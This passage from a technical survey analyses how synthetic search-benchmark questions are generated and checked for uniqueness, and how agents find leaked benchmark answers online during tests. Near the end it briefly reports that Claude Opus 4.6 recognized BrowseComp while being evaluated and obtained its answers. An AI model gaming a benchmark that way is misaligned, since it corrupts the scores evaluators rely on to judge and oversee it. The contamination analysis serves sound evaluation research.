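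The low scores are also weaker evidence than they look, because the two benchmarks used different difficulty filters. According to *LakeQA* (2026), BrowseComp's writers had to make sure that models of the time, such as GPT-4 and an early research agent, failed each question, and that up to five simple searches didn't reveal the answer. They also revised any question that another person could solve in ten minutes. LoHoSearch's questions were filtered against DeepSeek-V3.2, a much stronger model. Human-written questions would also have looked harder after that filter. *SearchArt* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 65% on BrowseComp-ZH, a human-written Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp.

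By a rough calculation, LoHoSearch's filter could account for more than half of the 49-point gap between GPT-5.5's scores on BrowseComp and LoHoSearch. Suppose that GPT-5.5 would solve 84 of 100 human-written questions, matching its reported BrowseComp score, and that DeepSeek-V3.2 solves 65. If GPT-5.5 also solves all of those 65, removing them leaves 35 questions, of which it solves 19, or 54%. The filter alone would then have lowered its score by 30 points. This is probably close to the most it could do, because LoHoSearch's filter removed only questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 solved repeatedly.

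Using a single model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as the filter may also have put DeepSeek's models at a disadvantage, as happened to related models in the language tests that Phang and colleagues filtered. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may have this kind of bias, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also wrote the questions. The scores show no obvious effect, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second, and such a bias wouldn't explain why GPT-5.5 scored twice as high as Claude and Gemini, which have no connection to the filter. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro might have scored even higher with a different filter, and testing that would require filtering the same questions again with another company's model.

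The Wikidata questions from Chenene and colleagues are better evidence that structure makes questions hard, because their method doesn't filter out questions that models can solve. Small models with tools for exploring the database correctly answered 9 to 28 of 50 multi-hop questions, compared with 31 to 46 of 50 questions about a single named entity. Chenene and colleagues caution that the two sets differ in other ways, so this doesn't yet show that more layers or more conditions cause the difficulty.

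People can also write questions that strong models fail. GPT-5.5 answered only 46% of the human-written Korean questions from Lee and colleagues, partly because it was limited to ten searches. The disadvantage that LoHoSearch describes for human writers is mostly a lack of information. A person who could look up how many albums link to a producer could choose clues as carefully as the program does, and might avoid the one about the namesake.

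The most useful number missing from LoHoSearch is the share of its questions that the filter removed because DeepSeek-V3.2 solved them. If that share was small, the graph made the questions hard, but if it was large, much of the difficulty came from the filter, and human-written questions put through the same filter might have been nearly as hard.

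## Making clues vague while keeping one answer

Before a model writes any of the question, LoHoSearch's program chooses links that leave many candidates. Other generators start with a plain chain of facts, then make the clues vaguer until nobody can search for them directly. Each change can make a second answer fit, so several programs from 2026 also search for other answers that fit the clues.

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes one such program step by step. The K2 Team, at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released six open language models in November 2026 and used the program to write some of their training questions about searching.

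As with WebDancer's questions, an occasional wrong answer does less harm in training than it would in a benchmark, but it still does some. If a question has two valid answers, training penalizes the model for finding the one that nobody recorded. Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Marco DeepResearch* that such questions make training "biased and unstable".

### From a walk through Wikipedia to a question

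K2's program works on a saved copy of Wikipedia. It starts at one article and follows links from there. At each step it favors articles that many others link to, so that it ends somewhere recognizable. In an invented example, it starts at the Gull Point lighthouse, moves to Ida Marsh, the engineer who built it, and ends at her birthplace, Port Ansel.

A link alone doesn't show how two articles are related, so for each link the program finds the passage that mentions the next article and extracts the relation and a supporting quotation. If this fails for any link, the program drops the whole chain. This should remove most links that express no real relation, like the one between two namesakes that ended up in a LoHoSearch question.

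The program then composes the question in reverse, from the recognizable end to the hidden one. It refers to each entity in between only by its relation to the one before:

> An engineer was born in Port Ansel. Which lighthouse did the engineer complete in 1871?

The agent can't look for the lighthouse until it has identified Marsh. It also has more candidates to check than the program did. Marsh's article gives only one birthplace, but hundreds of people may have been born in Port Ansel, including several engineers.

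### When a year becomes a decade

To check answer uniqueness, the program lists every entity that satisfies the final relation. Here that means every lighthouse Marsh built.

| Lighthouse | Completed | Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Gull Point | 1871 | Octagonal |
| Sand Head | 1876 | Round |
| Marrow Rock | 1883 | Octagonal |
| Kettle Island | 1889 | Round |

"Completed in 1871" fits only the Gull Point lighthouse, but it is easy to search for. If the writer changes it to "completed in the 1870s", Sand Head fits too. Adding "with an octagonal tower" rules out Sand Head and leaves only Gull Point. The question needs both clues, because the octagonal tower alone also fits two lighthouses.

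K2's program adds attributes in the same way when its list contains more than one entity. Together, the attributes must rule out every other entity on the list, but each one must be generic enough to describe many other things. Octagonal towers are common, so searching for one doesn't lead to Gull Point. The clue "the only lighthouse in the country with a green lantern" would also rule out Sand Head, but it would give the answer away.

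The blurring can go much further than a decade. *FORT-Searcher* (2026), which describes another generator of training questions, gives the examples of changing 1863 to the second half of the nineteenth century, 16,000 to "more than ten thousand", and Harvard to an Ivy League university. If the candidates are spread evenly over a century, a decade leaves about ten times as many as a single year, and half a century leaves fifty times as many. Adding an attribute that one candidate in ten shares would reduce the decade's candidates to about the number for a single year. Doing the same for the half-century would take two unrelated attributes that each fit about one candidate in seven.

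K2's list covers only the last step, so it can miss a second answer. After making the list, the program replaces the names of entities in the middle of the chain with descriptions drawn from their own articles. Marsh might become "an engineer who trained as a shipbuilder". If another engineer from Port Ansel also trained as a shipbuilder and built an octagonal lighthouse in the 1870s, the question has a second answer that isn't on the list of Marsh's lighthouses. An automatic check rejects any description that still contains the original name, but the K2 Team doesn't mention looking again for other answers after the replacement.

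The gap matters less in training than it would on the live web. The team keeps only questions that an agent can answer with the search tool it will later use, which covers about 26 million Wikipedia passages. A rival answer outside that collection does no harm because the agent will never find it. In a benchmark on the live web, an agent could find that answer, and even LoHoSearch's much stricter graph checks don't remove the problem.

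### A gate with two sides

The K2 Team sets difficulty by separately varying the number of hops and the number of entities that are described instead of named. The easiest of its five levels has two hops and no described entities, and the hardest has six hops and four described entities. Harder levels have more questions.

These settings only predict how hard a question will be, so the team also measures its difficulty. A strong model without search must fail all eight of its attempts, which shows that the question requires searching. An agent with the search tool must succeed at least once in eight attempts, which shows that the question can be answered. To exclude easy questions, the team also requires the agent's success rate over its first four attempts to stay below a ceiling that depends on the level.

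The team doesn't give the ceilings. The table is based on an assumed ceiling of two successes in the first four attempts, for a question that has already passed the closed-book test.

| Agent's chance of matching the gold answer, per attempt | Question's chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 30% | 86% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 90% | 5% |

The first row gives the gate's main advantage over a filter that only requires failure, such as K-BrowseComp's. If a gold answer is wrong, an agent will rarely reach it unless some page contains the same mistake, so the gate removes most of the faulty questions that the other filter would keep.

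The gate is much less effective at catching questions with two answers. Suppose an agent solves a question on 90% of attempts, so the question would probably fail the gate as too easy. If a clue is then made so vague that a second answer fits equally well, the agent might split those successes evenly between the two answers. It would then match the gold answer on 45% of attempts, and the question's chance of passing the gate would rise from 5% to 75%. Training methods like WebDancer's, which skip questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, would also keep this question.

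Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch-9K*, show the risk of making clues vague without ensuring that each question keeps one answer. They generated 9,000 questions at three levels of vagueness and checked them with automatic rules. The 3,974 questions that a strong search agent failed became a "Hard" subset, and 1,774 of those became a test set. If 5% of the original questions were faulty and the agent failed all of the faulty ones, about 11% of the Hard subset would be faulty.

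Their sample question also shows that blurring can make a clue false. It asks for the academic library that holds part of the Codex Sinaiticus, an ancient biblical manuscript, in a city that was divided during the Cold War. The gold answer is Leipzig University Library, but Leipzig was in East Germany and wasn't itself divided, as Berlin was. The agent whose solution appears with the question accepted Leipzig anyway, so a successful attempt doesn't prove that every clue is true.

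### Looking for rivals in the blurred question

Zhu and colleagues, at Alibaba, use three model roles to check that a question has only one answer. A Generator starts with two or three vague conditions on the answer, such as a period, a region or a category. An Attacker searches for something else that meets all of them. If it finds one, an Analyzer adds a condition that excludes it, and the Attacker tries again. The loop ends when the Attacker finds nothing and there are enough conditions, or after ten rounds.

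For the lighthouse question, the Attacker would look for any lighthouse that fits the whole description, not just one of Marsh's, so it could find the shipbuilder's lighthouse that K2's list leaves out. Zhu and colleagues argue that the process must make progress because each new condition removes at least some counterexamples. But it removes only those the Attacker has found. If no search brings up the shipbuilder's lighthouse, the loop stops even though that lighthouse still fits the description.

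In *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, the MiroMind Team (2026) worries more about clues that give the answer away. The team's generator builds a tree with the answer at the root and other entities branching off it. Before any blurring, a model has to identify the answer from the facts that connect it to its nearest neighbors. For entities further out, a search agent only has to narrow each one down to a few candidates.

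The program then looks at the outermost entities, which the question will describe. "Louvre Pyramid" immediately suggests the Louvre, so the program would replace the name with a description of what the pyramid is or does. If a model can still name the entity from the description, the program writes a new one.

This test rewards any vagueness, useful or not. The team's example of a good description is "a royal residence in southern England". A model may fail to name the intended building because the description requires more reasoning, or because it fits both Windsor Castle and Osborne House. The looser test makes this worse. If three entities near the answer could each be any of five candidates, there are 125 possible combinations, and the uniqueness test covers only the intended one. Any of the other 124 could lead to a different answer.

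Chen and colleagues, who built the Bathys agents, check again after blurring the clues. They took their method from *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) and illustrate it with a question that asks what year a film came out. One of the film's actors played Ivan Locke in *Locke*, another played Winston Churchill in *Darkest Hour*, and a third played Charlie Croker in the 1969 version of *The Italian Job*. The actors are Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine, the film is *The Dark Knight Rises*, and the answer is 2012.

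Their rule is that any two of the clues must leave at least two possible answers, while all of them together leave one film. Since the answer here is a year, the films that fit two clues must not all come from the same year, or an agent would have no reason to use the third clue. Hardy and Oldman satisfy the rule because they also appeared together in *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy* (2011). But they both appeared in *Lawless* (2012) too, so an agent that ignores Caine and settles on *Lawless* gets the right year from the wrong film. The writer could prevent this by asking for the film's title.

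After choosing the clues, the program replaces names with broader descriptions and then widens exact dates and places into ranges. Two agents with web access examine the result separately:

1. The difficulty agent sees only the question and attempts it repeatedly. Its success rate must be below a set limit.
2. The uniqueness agent tries to solve the question and searches for rival answers. Only then does it see the gold answer and the evidence.

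It helps to check difficulty and uniqueness separately, because a failed attempt could mean either that the question is hard or that it has another valid answer. In K-BrowseComp's AI-written set, a valid rival answer counted as evidence of difficulty. When the checks are separate, such an answer counts against the question, however hard it is.

If a question fails a check, the program weakens a clue that reveals too much or restores a missing fact that would exclude a rival answer. Fixing one problem can cause the other, so the program repeats all its checks after each repair and discards the question if it still fails after a set number of repairs. A repair could still remove a rival that the uniqueness agent can find and introduce one that it can't.

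In the Glasseek version, a strong model has to solve each question from scratch and reach the gold answer. If a later solver fails, the program labels the question hard and sends it back to check whether it is solvable and has only one answer.

These checks can still miss a second answer that fits the clues. Wide ranges easily allow one, as Chen and colleagues found with the BrowseComp question that Matthew Modine also fits.

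### Four votes from twenty models

*SciLENS* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a vote to check questions about scientific papers. Its generator follows citations between papers, starting with a simple question and making it harder by adding links to other papers. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of twenty, then each run their own searches and judge whether the gold answer is correct and whether it is the only correct one. The question is kept only if all four judge the answer to be both correct and unique.

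Suppose that each checker wrongly accepts 30% of bad questions, and that the checkers' mistakes are independent. The chance that all four accept a bad question is

0.3<sup>4</sup> = 0.0081,

or less than 1%. If each accepts 90% of good questions, the share of good ones that survives is

0.9<sup>4</sup> = 0.656,

or about 66%. Losing a third of the good questions is affordable for a program that can generate more. But the losses probably aren't random. Checkers are more likely to reject a good question when its evidence is hard to find, so a unanimous vote may leave an easier set.

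The 1% figure depends on the checkers making different mistakes. To see how much this matters, suppose that some bad questions get past every checker, perhaps because no ordinary search finds the paper containing the rival answer. Each checker passes the other bad questions independently, at whatever rate keeps the overall average at 30%. The last column assumes that 20% of the questions were bad before the vote and that 66% of the good ones survive it.

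| Bad questions that fool every checker | Bad questions that pass | Bad share of the final set |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 3.7% |
| 25% | 25% | 8.7% |

Each checker's accuracy is the same in every row, yet about 30 times as many bad questions pass the vote in the last row as in the first. Adding a fifth or tenth checker would hardly help, because most of the bad questions that still pass are ones that every checker misses.

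SciLENS's twenty models come from only two companies, fourteen from OpenAI and six from Anthropic, so all four checkers come from the same company in about 21% of draws. Several models are closely related, such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1-chat. Models from different companies can also share mistakes if they learned from similar text or search the same collection.

Independent attempts can fail in the same way too. While making science tasks for K2-Horizon, the K2 Team gave a materials question to one model four times. Each time, the model divided by 1,000 in a unit conversion when it should have multiplied. The team's marking programs had a similar problem. A program that worked out the answer in the same way as the recorded solution could share its mistake and reject every correct answer. The team now uses an independent check that puts the expected answer back into the original problem.

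To estimate how often their checkers make the same mistake, Zheng and colleagues could take questions with a confirmed answer and delete the clue that rules out a known rival answer. They could then count how many of these faulty questions pass the checkers' vote. The estimate would matter most for the two 500-question benchmarks they also built from citation data with automatic checks, because shared mistakes there affect the scores.

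### Do the checks improve training?

Of the five teams, only Zhu and colleagues describe a human review of the questions or an ablation (a test with one step removed) that covers their uniqueness check. The K2, MiroMind, Bathys and SciLENS teams describe neither for their question generators. SciLENS has ablations, but they remove tools or parts of the training reward, not the vote.

Zhu and colleagues reviewed 100 questions by hand and found a clear mismatch between question and answer in fewer than 10%. If they found nine mismatches, the true rate could be as high as about 16%. They don't say whether the reviewers searched for other answers that fit, so the figure mainly measures whether the gold answers were correct. An error rate close to 10% may be acceptable in training, but it would be about twice the rate FineVerify found in BrowseComp-Plus.

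The same team found that a leading agent correctly answered 29.0% of the questions the team generated and 51.7% of questions from open datasets, and took this as a sign that the generated questions were harder. Faulty questions would also lower the first number. But if 10% of the generated questions had a wrong gold answer and the agent failed them all, it would still have correctly answered only about 32% of the rest, so faults at that rate would explain little of the gap.

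For the ablation, Zhu and colleagues compared a model trained on questions that had gone through the Attacker's loop with a model trained on an equal number of questions that hadn't. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Training questions | BrowseComp, 200 questions | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA | xBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the loop | 14.2 | 24.5 | 55.3 | 67.0 |
| With the loop | 13.8 | 26.8 | 57.6 | 68.3 |

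The model trained on checked questions did slightly better on three benchmarks and slightly worse on BrowseComp. The gains are small enough that they could be due to chance: about seven questions out of 289 on BrowseComp-ZH, and between one and three questions on each of the other two. The results are consistent with the idea that faulty questions do limited damage in training, but the team did not count how many faulty questions the loop removed. If it removed few, that would also explain the small effect.

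The Glasseek results are more impressive but harder to interpret. A small model that scored 18.3% on BrowseComp reached 55.5% on a sample of the benchmark's questions after the first stage of training, and Pang and colleagues credit the quality of their data. But that data includes both the questions and complete records of successful searches for the model to imitate. To find out what the uniqueness check contributed, they would have to train the same model on the same number of unchecked questions, as Zhu and colleagues did.

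## When agents find the benchmark's answers online

The checks described so far happen before a benchmark is published. Afterwards, people copy its questions and answers onto other web pages, where an agent can find them during a test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination* after finding copies of test questions among the sources that agents retrieved from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets and models.

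Benchmark builders often post their question sets on Hugging Face or GitHub and print examples in their papers. Other researchers then publish complete records of their agents' searches, which repeat the questions. Restricting downloads doesn't stop the questions from spreading. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, both limit access, but Han and colleagues found unrestricted copies that other users had uploaded. Some uploaders had removed the canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps developers keep test questions out of training data.

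A copy online can turn a synthesis question back into a lookup question. An agent normally has to combine several pages to answer the Port Ansel question about the engineer's other lighthouse. But if a dataset page shows the question beside its answer, one search for a phrase from the question may be enough. Obfuscation may make the copy easier to find, because few other pages will match the odd wording.

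### Three levels of leakage

In June 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, divided the problem into three levels according to what the agent finds:

- **Benchmark metadata.** The search results include an address that points to a benchmark, such as a dataset page with "medqa" in its name. The agent hasn't opened the page yet.
- **Question context.** The agent opens a page that contains the question's wording, or the passage it was based on, but not the answer. A paper that prints the lighthouse question as a sample would count.
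- **Explicit answer.** The page contains both the question and the answer. In one of the team's examples, an agent was working through a medical question when it found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site. It abandoned its own reasoning and gave that answer.

The second level, as defined, doesn't suit browsing benchmarks, because a browsing agent is supposed to find the passage behind a question. For those benchmarks, only a copy of the question itself should count.

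The team detected each level differently. For metadata, a program compared the addresses in the search results with a list of patterns. The list includes the benchmarks' names and exam-preparation sites, but also all of GitHub and general words such as "test" and "question". A page about blood tests could therefore count as metadata leakage, and the repository that an agent needs for the ELKI question would count too.

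To detect question context, the program measured the longest stretch of text that a page had in common with the question, as a fraction of the question's length. To detect explicit answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro judged whether the page contained both long verbatim parts of the question and the correct answer. People checked the 39 cases it flagged on one benchmark and agreed with 37. On part of another benchmark, it found 83% of the cases that people had identified, but they had identified at most 12.

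### How often each level occurred

Wang and colleagues used six sets of medical questions, nearly all multiple choice. Their main agent was Tongyi Deep Research, an openly available model from Alibaba that shows every search and page it uses. The leakage columns give the share of questions where each level of leakage occurred at least once.

| Benchmark | Questions | Metadata | Context | Answer | Score without search | Score with search |
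|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 32% | 2% | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 30% | 3% | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74% | 14% | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 41% | 0% | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 48% | 3% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 32% | 4% | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |

MedMCQA has by far the most leaked answers. Its questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, which many revision sites reproduce. HLE-149 is a checked set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

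On most of the benchmarks, agents that found a question's text were more likely to find its answer later in the same attempt. Publishing questions without answers may therefore still help agents find the answers, although an agent that searches for the exact wording would be more likely to find both anyway.

The team also gave 100 MedQA questions to three commercial agents. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them. Yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so a high leakage rate doesn't necessarily raise the score much. Step Deep Research had a leakage rate of 9%. Valyu, which appears to search selected sources, had no leakage. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from research abstracts that Valyu can search, its rate was 65% or 78% (the paper gives both figures).

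### Where the 4% comes from

Wang and colleagues report that leakage inflated scores by up to 4% on HLE-149, but they don't show the calculation. The figure matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 without any sign of leakage (20.8%).

The two groups in this comparison contain different questions, so it works only if they are equally hard. The team states this as an assumption, but its results make it doubtful. The same subtraction gives −1.5 points for MedQA and −2.9 for MedMCQA, which would mean leakage lowered those scores. On HLE-149, the agent correctly answered 16 of the 77 questions without leakage and 21 of the 72 with it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time.

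The number of leaked answers also limits how much they can inflate the score. The agent found an explicit answer for only three HLE-149 questions and got all three right. Without those three correct answers, its score would have been only 2 points lower. Most of the 4 points must come from questions where the program found only a suspicious web address. Search improved the score by 9.4 points in total, so the known leaks explain little of that gain, although undetected leaks could raise the limit.

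Leaked answers may have inflated the agent's MedMCQA score by more than 4%. The agent found explicit answers to 507 questions and got about 481 right. If it would have scored 72.5% on those questions without the leaks, which was its average without search, the leaks added about 114 correct answers, or 5.4 points. If it would have scored 90.2%, as it did on questions with no sign of leakage, they added only about 1.1 points. The range is wide because nobody knows how the agent would have done on these questions without the leaks.

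Wang and colleagues also compared the agent's answers just before and just after it found a leaked answer. On MedQA, accuracy rose from 8% to 90%. Both figures cover the same questions, so this comparison is better evidence that leaked answers affect accuracy. But an agent that hadn't yet proposed an answer was counted as wrong, so the 8% figure is too low to show how much leaked answers inflate accuracy.

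### Rerunning the same questions

A better method is to find the questions where a leak occurred and run them again with the leaks blocked. Han and colleagues did this with agents from the search company Perplexity. The agents had found copies on Hugging Face for about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and less often for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. With Hugging Face blocked, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the leaks would add less than half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam.

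Pang and colleagues, who built Glasseek, did the same for BrowseComp with five agents. They counted a leak only if a program flagged a search or web address and a language model confirmed that the returned page closely matched the question. Readers can also use their figures to calculate what the results would have been under two simpler corrections, deleting the affected questions or marking them all wrong.

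| Agent | Questions with a leak | Original score | Delete them | Mark them wrong | Rerun with leaks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 63.4% | 59.8% | 53.1% | 58.3% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 68.6% | 66.5% | 60.3% | 65.9% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 66.0% | 69.6% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 64.2% | 63.6% | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 71.3% | 71.2% | 69.7% | 70.8% |

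Deleting contaminated questions sometimes removes easier ones and sometimes harder ones. Apodex-mini still answered 76% of its leaked questions correctly once the leaks were blocked, compared with about 64% of the rest, so deleting them would make its score too low. Agents-A1 answered only 46% of its leaked questions correctly after blocking, compared with about 60% of the rest, so deleting them would make its score too high. An agent stuck on a hard question probably searches more, which gives it more chances to find a copy. The differences for the last two agents in the table are uncertain because they rest on about 42 and 27 questions.

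Marking every affected question wrong lowers the score far too much, because agents can often answer without the leak. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that an improved check flagged 11 BrowseComp questions in a test with several agents. When the company reran those questions without the leaks, the agents still answered eight correctly, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. Anthropic reports that for Claude Sonnet 4.6, five of 11 stayed correct. In its single-agent tests, the company marked newly flagged answers wrong, which avoided the cost of rerunning the questions.

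Agents sometimes seek out a benchmark's answers deliberately. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognized BrowseComp while being tested on it and had obtained its answers. The OECD lists the event among its AI incidents.

### What each defence costs

Question writers have four main defences, and each leaves something open.

| Defence | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
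|---|---|---|
| Keep the test set private | Someone with access shares it, or a model already knows the facts | Outsiders can't check the gold answers |
| Block websites | Copies appear on other sites | Agents lose legitimate sources |
| Use a fixed document collection | Models answer from memory | People have to assemble and check the documents |
| Write new questions | The new set leaks in turn | The work has to be repeated |

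A private test set is the simplest defence, but it makes mistakes harder to find. Researchers could identify the second actor and the false clues in BrowseComp because they had its questions and gold answers. As a compromise, DeepSynth published the answers to only a third of its questions. This keeps the other answers off dataset pages, but outsiders have to work each one out before they can dispute it.

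Blocking sites takes little effort, and Chen and colleagues blocked all of Hugging Face when they tested their Bathys agents. Pang and colleagues also blocked GitHub repositories and any address or search containing a benchmark's name. Blocking GitHub repositories would make the ELKI question much harder or impossible, since its evidence is on GitHub. It could also make leakage look worse than it was, because some of the lost accuracy in the reruns may come from losing access to legitimate pages. For questions that draw on GitHub, it would be better to block only known copies of the benchmark and addresses that name it.

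No list of blocked sites is sure to be complete. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build their own solutions, used a long list and still had a language model check all 60 runs for leaked answers. Han and colleagues instead limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, which suggests that later pages had helped, though some of those pages may have been legitimate. This method would suit browsing questions about settled facts, but it works only if the search engine records when each page appeared.

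Blocking also doesn't stop a model from using answers it already knows. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without searching. Models may have learned some of these answers from leaked copies of the benchmark and others from ordinary web pages.

A fixed collection of documents such as BrowseComp-Plus keeps out copies of the questions, as long as its builders don't include any by mistake. But checking the documents takes a lot of work, models can still answer from memory, and the results show less about how an agent would perform on the live web.

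New questions keep agents from relying on memory or existing copies of the answers, at least for a while. *LiveBrowseComp* drew the recent facts for its 335 questions from databases of news, films, games, sports, earthquakes and software flaws. It left out famous events because models can learn about them within days. Three people checked each question independently, and a fourth compared their results. Four models also made eight attempts each to generate rival answers for people to examine.

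The team acknowledges that this is expensive and difficult to scale. It also published the finished questions on Hugging Face, so copies can spread, and the facts they rely on will soon be old enough that new models may have learned them. Replacing the questions regularly would help, but then a change in an agent's score could come from the new questions rather than the agent. A program like DRBencher can produce replacements far more cheaply, but people would have to check each new batch, as they did the first.

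Whichever defence a question writer chooses, the people who run the test also have to look for leaks. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out that whether an agent finds an answer during a test depends on the particular run, so a benchmark's builders can't guarantee in advance that it won't happen. They recommend reporting with each score whether the agent had network access and whether anyone reviewed its records. In their review of published evaluations, 21 documents described tests where the model could obtain answers during the run, and only one of them fully reported how the evaluators had controlled for this.
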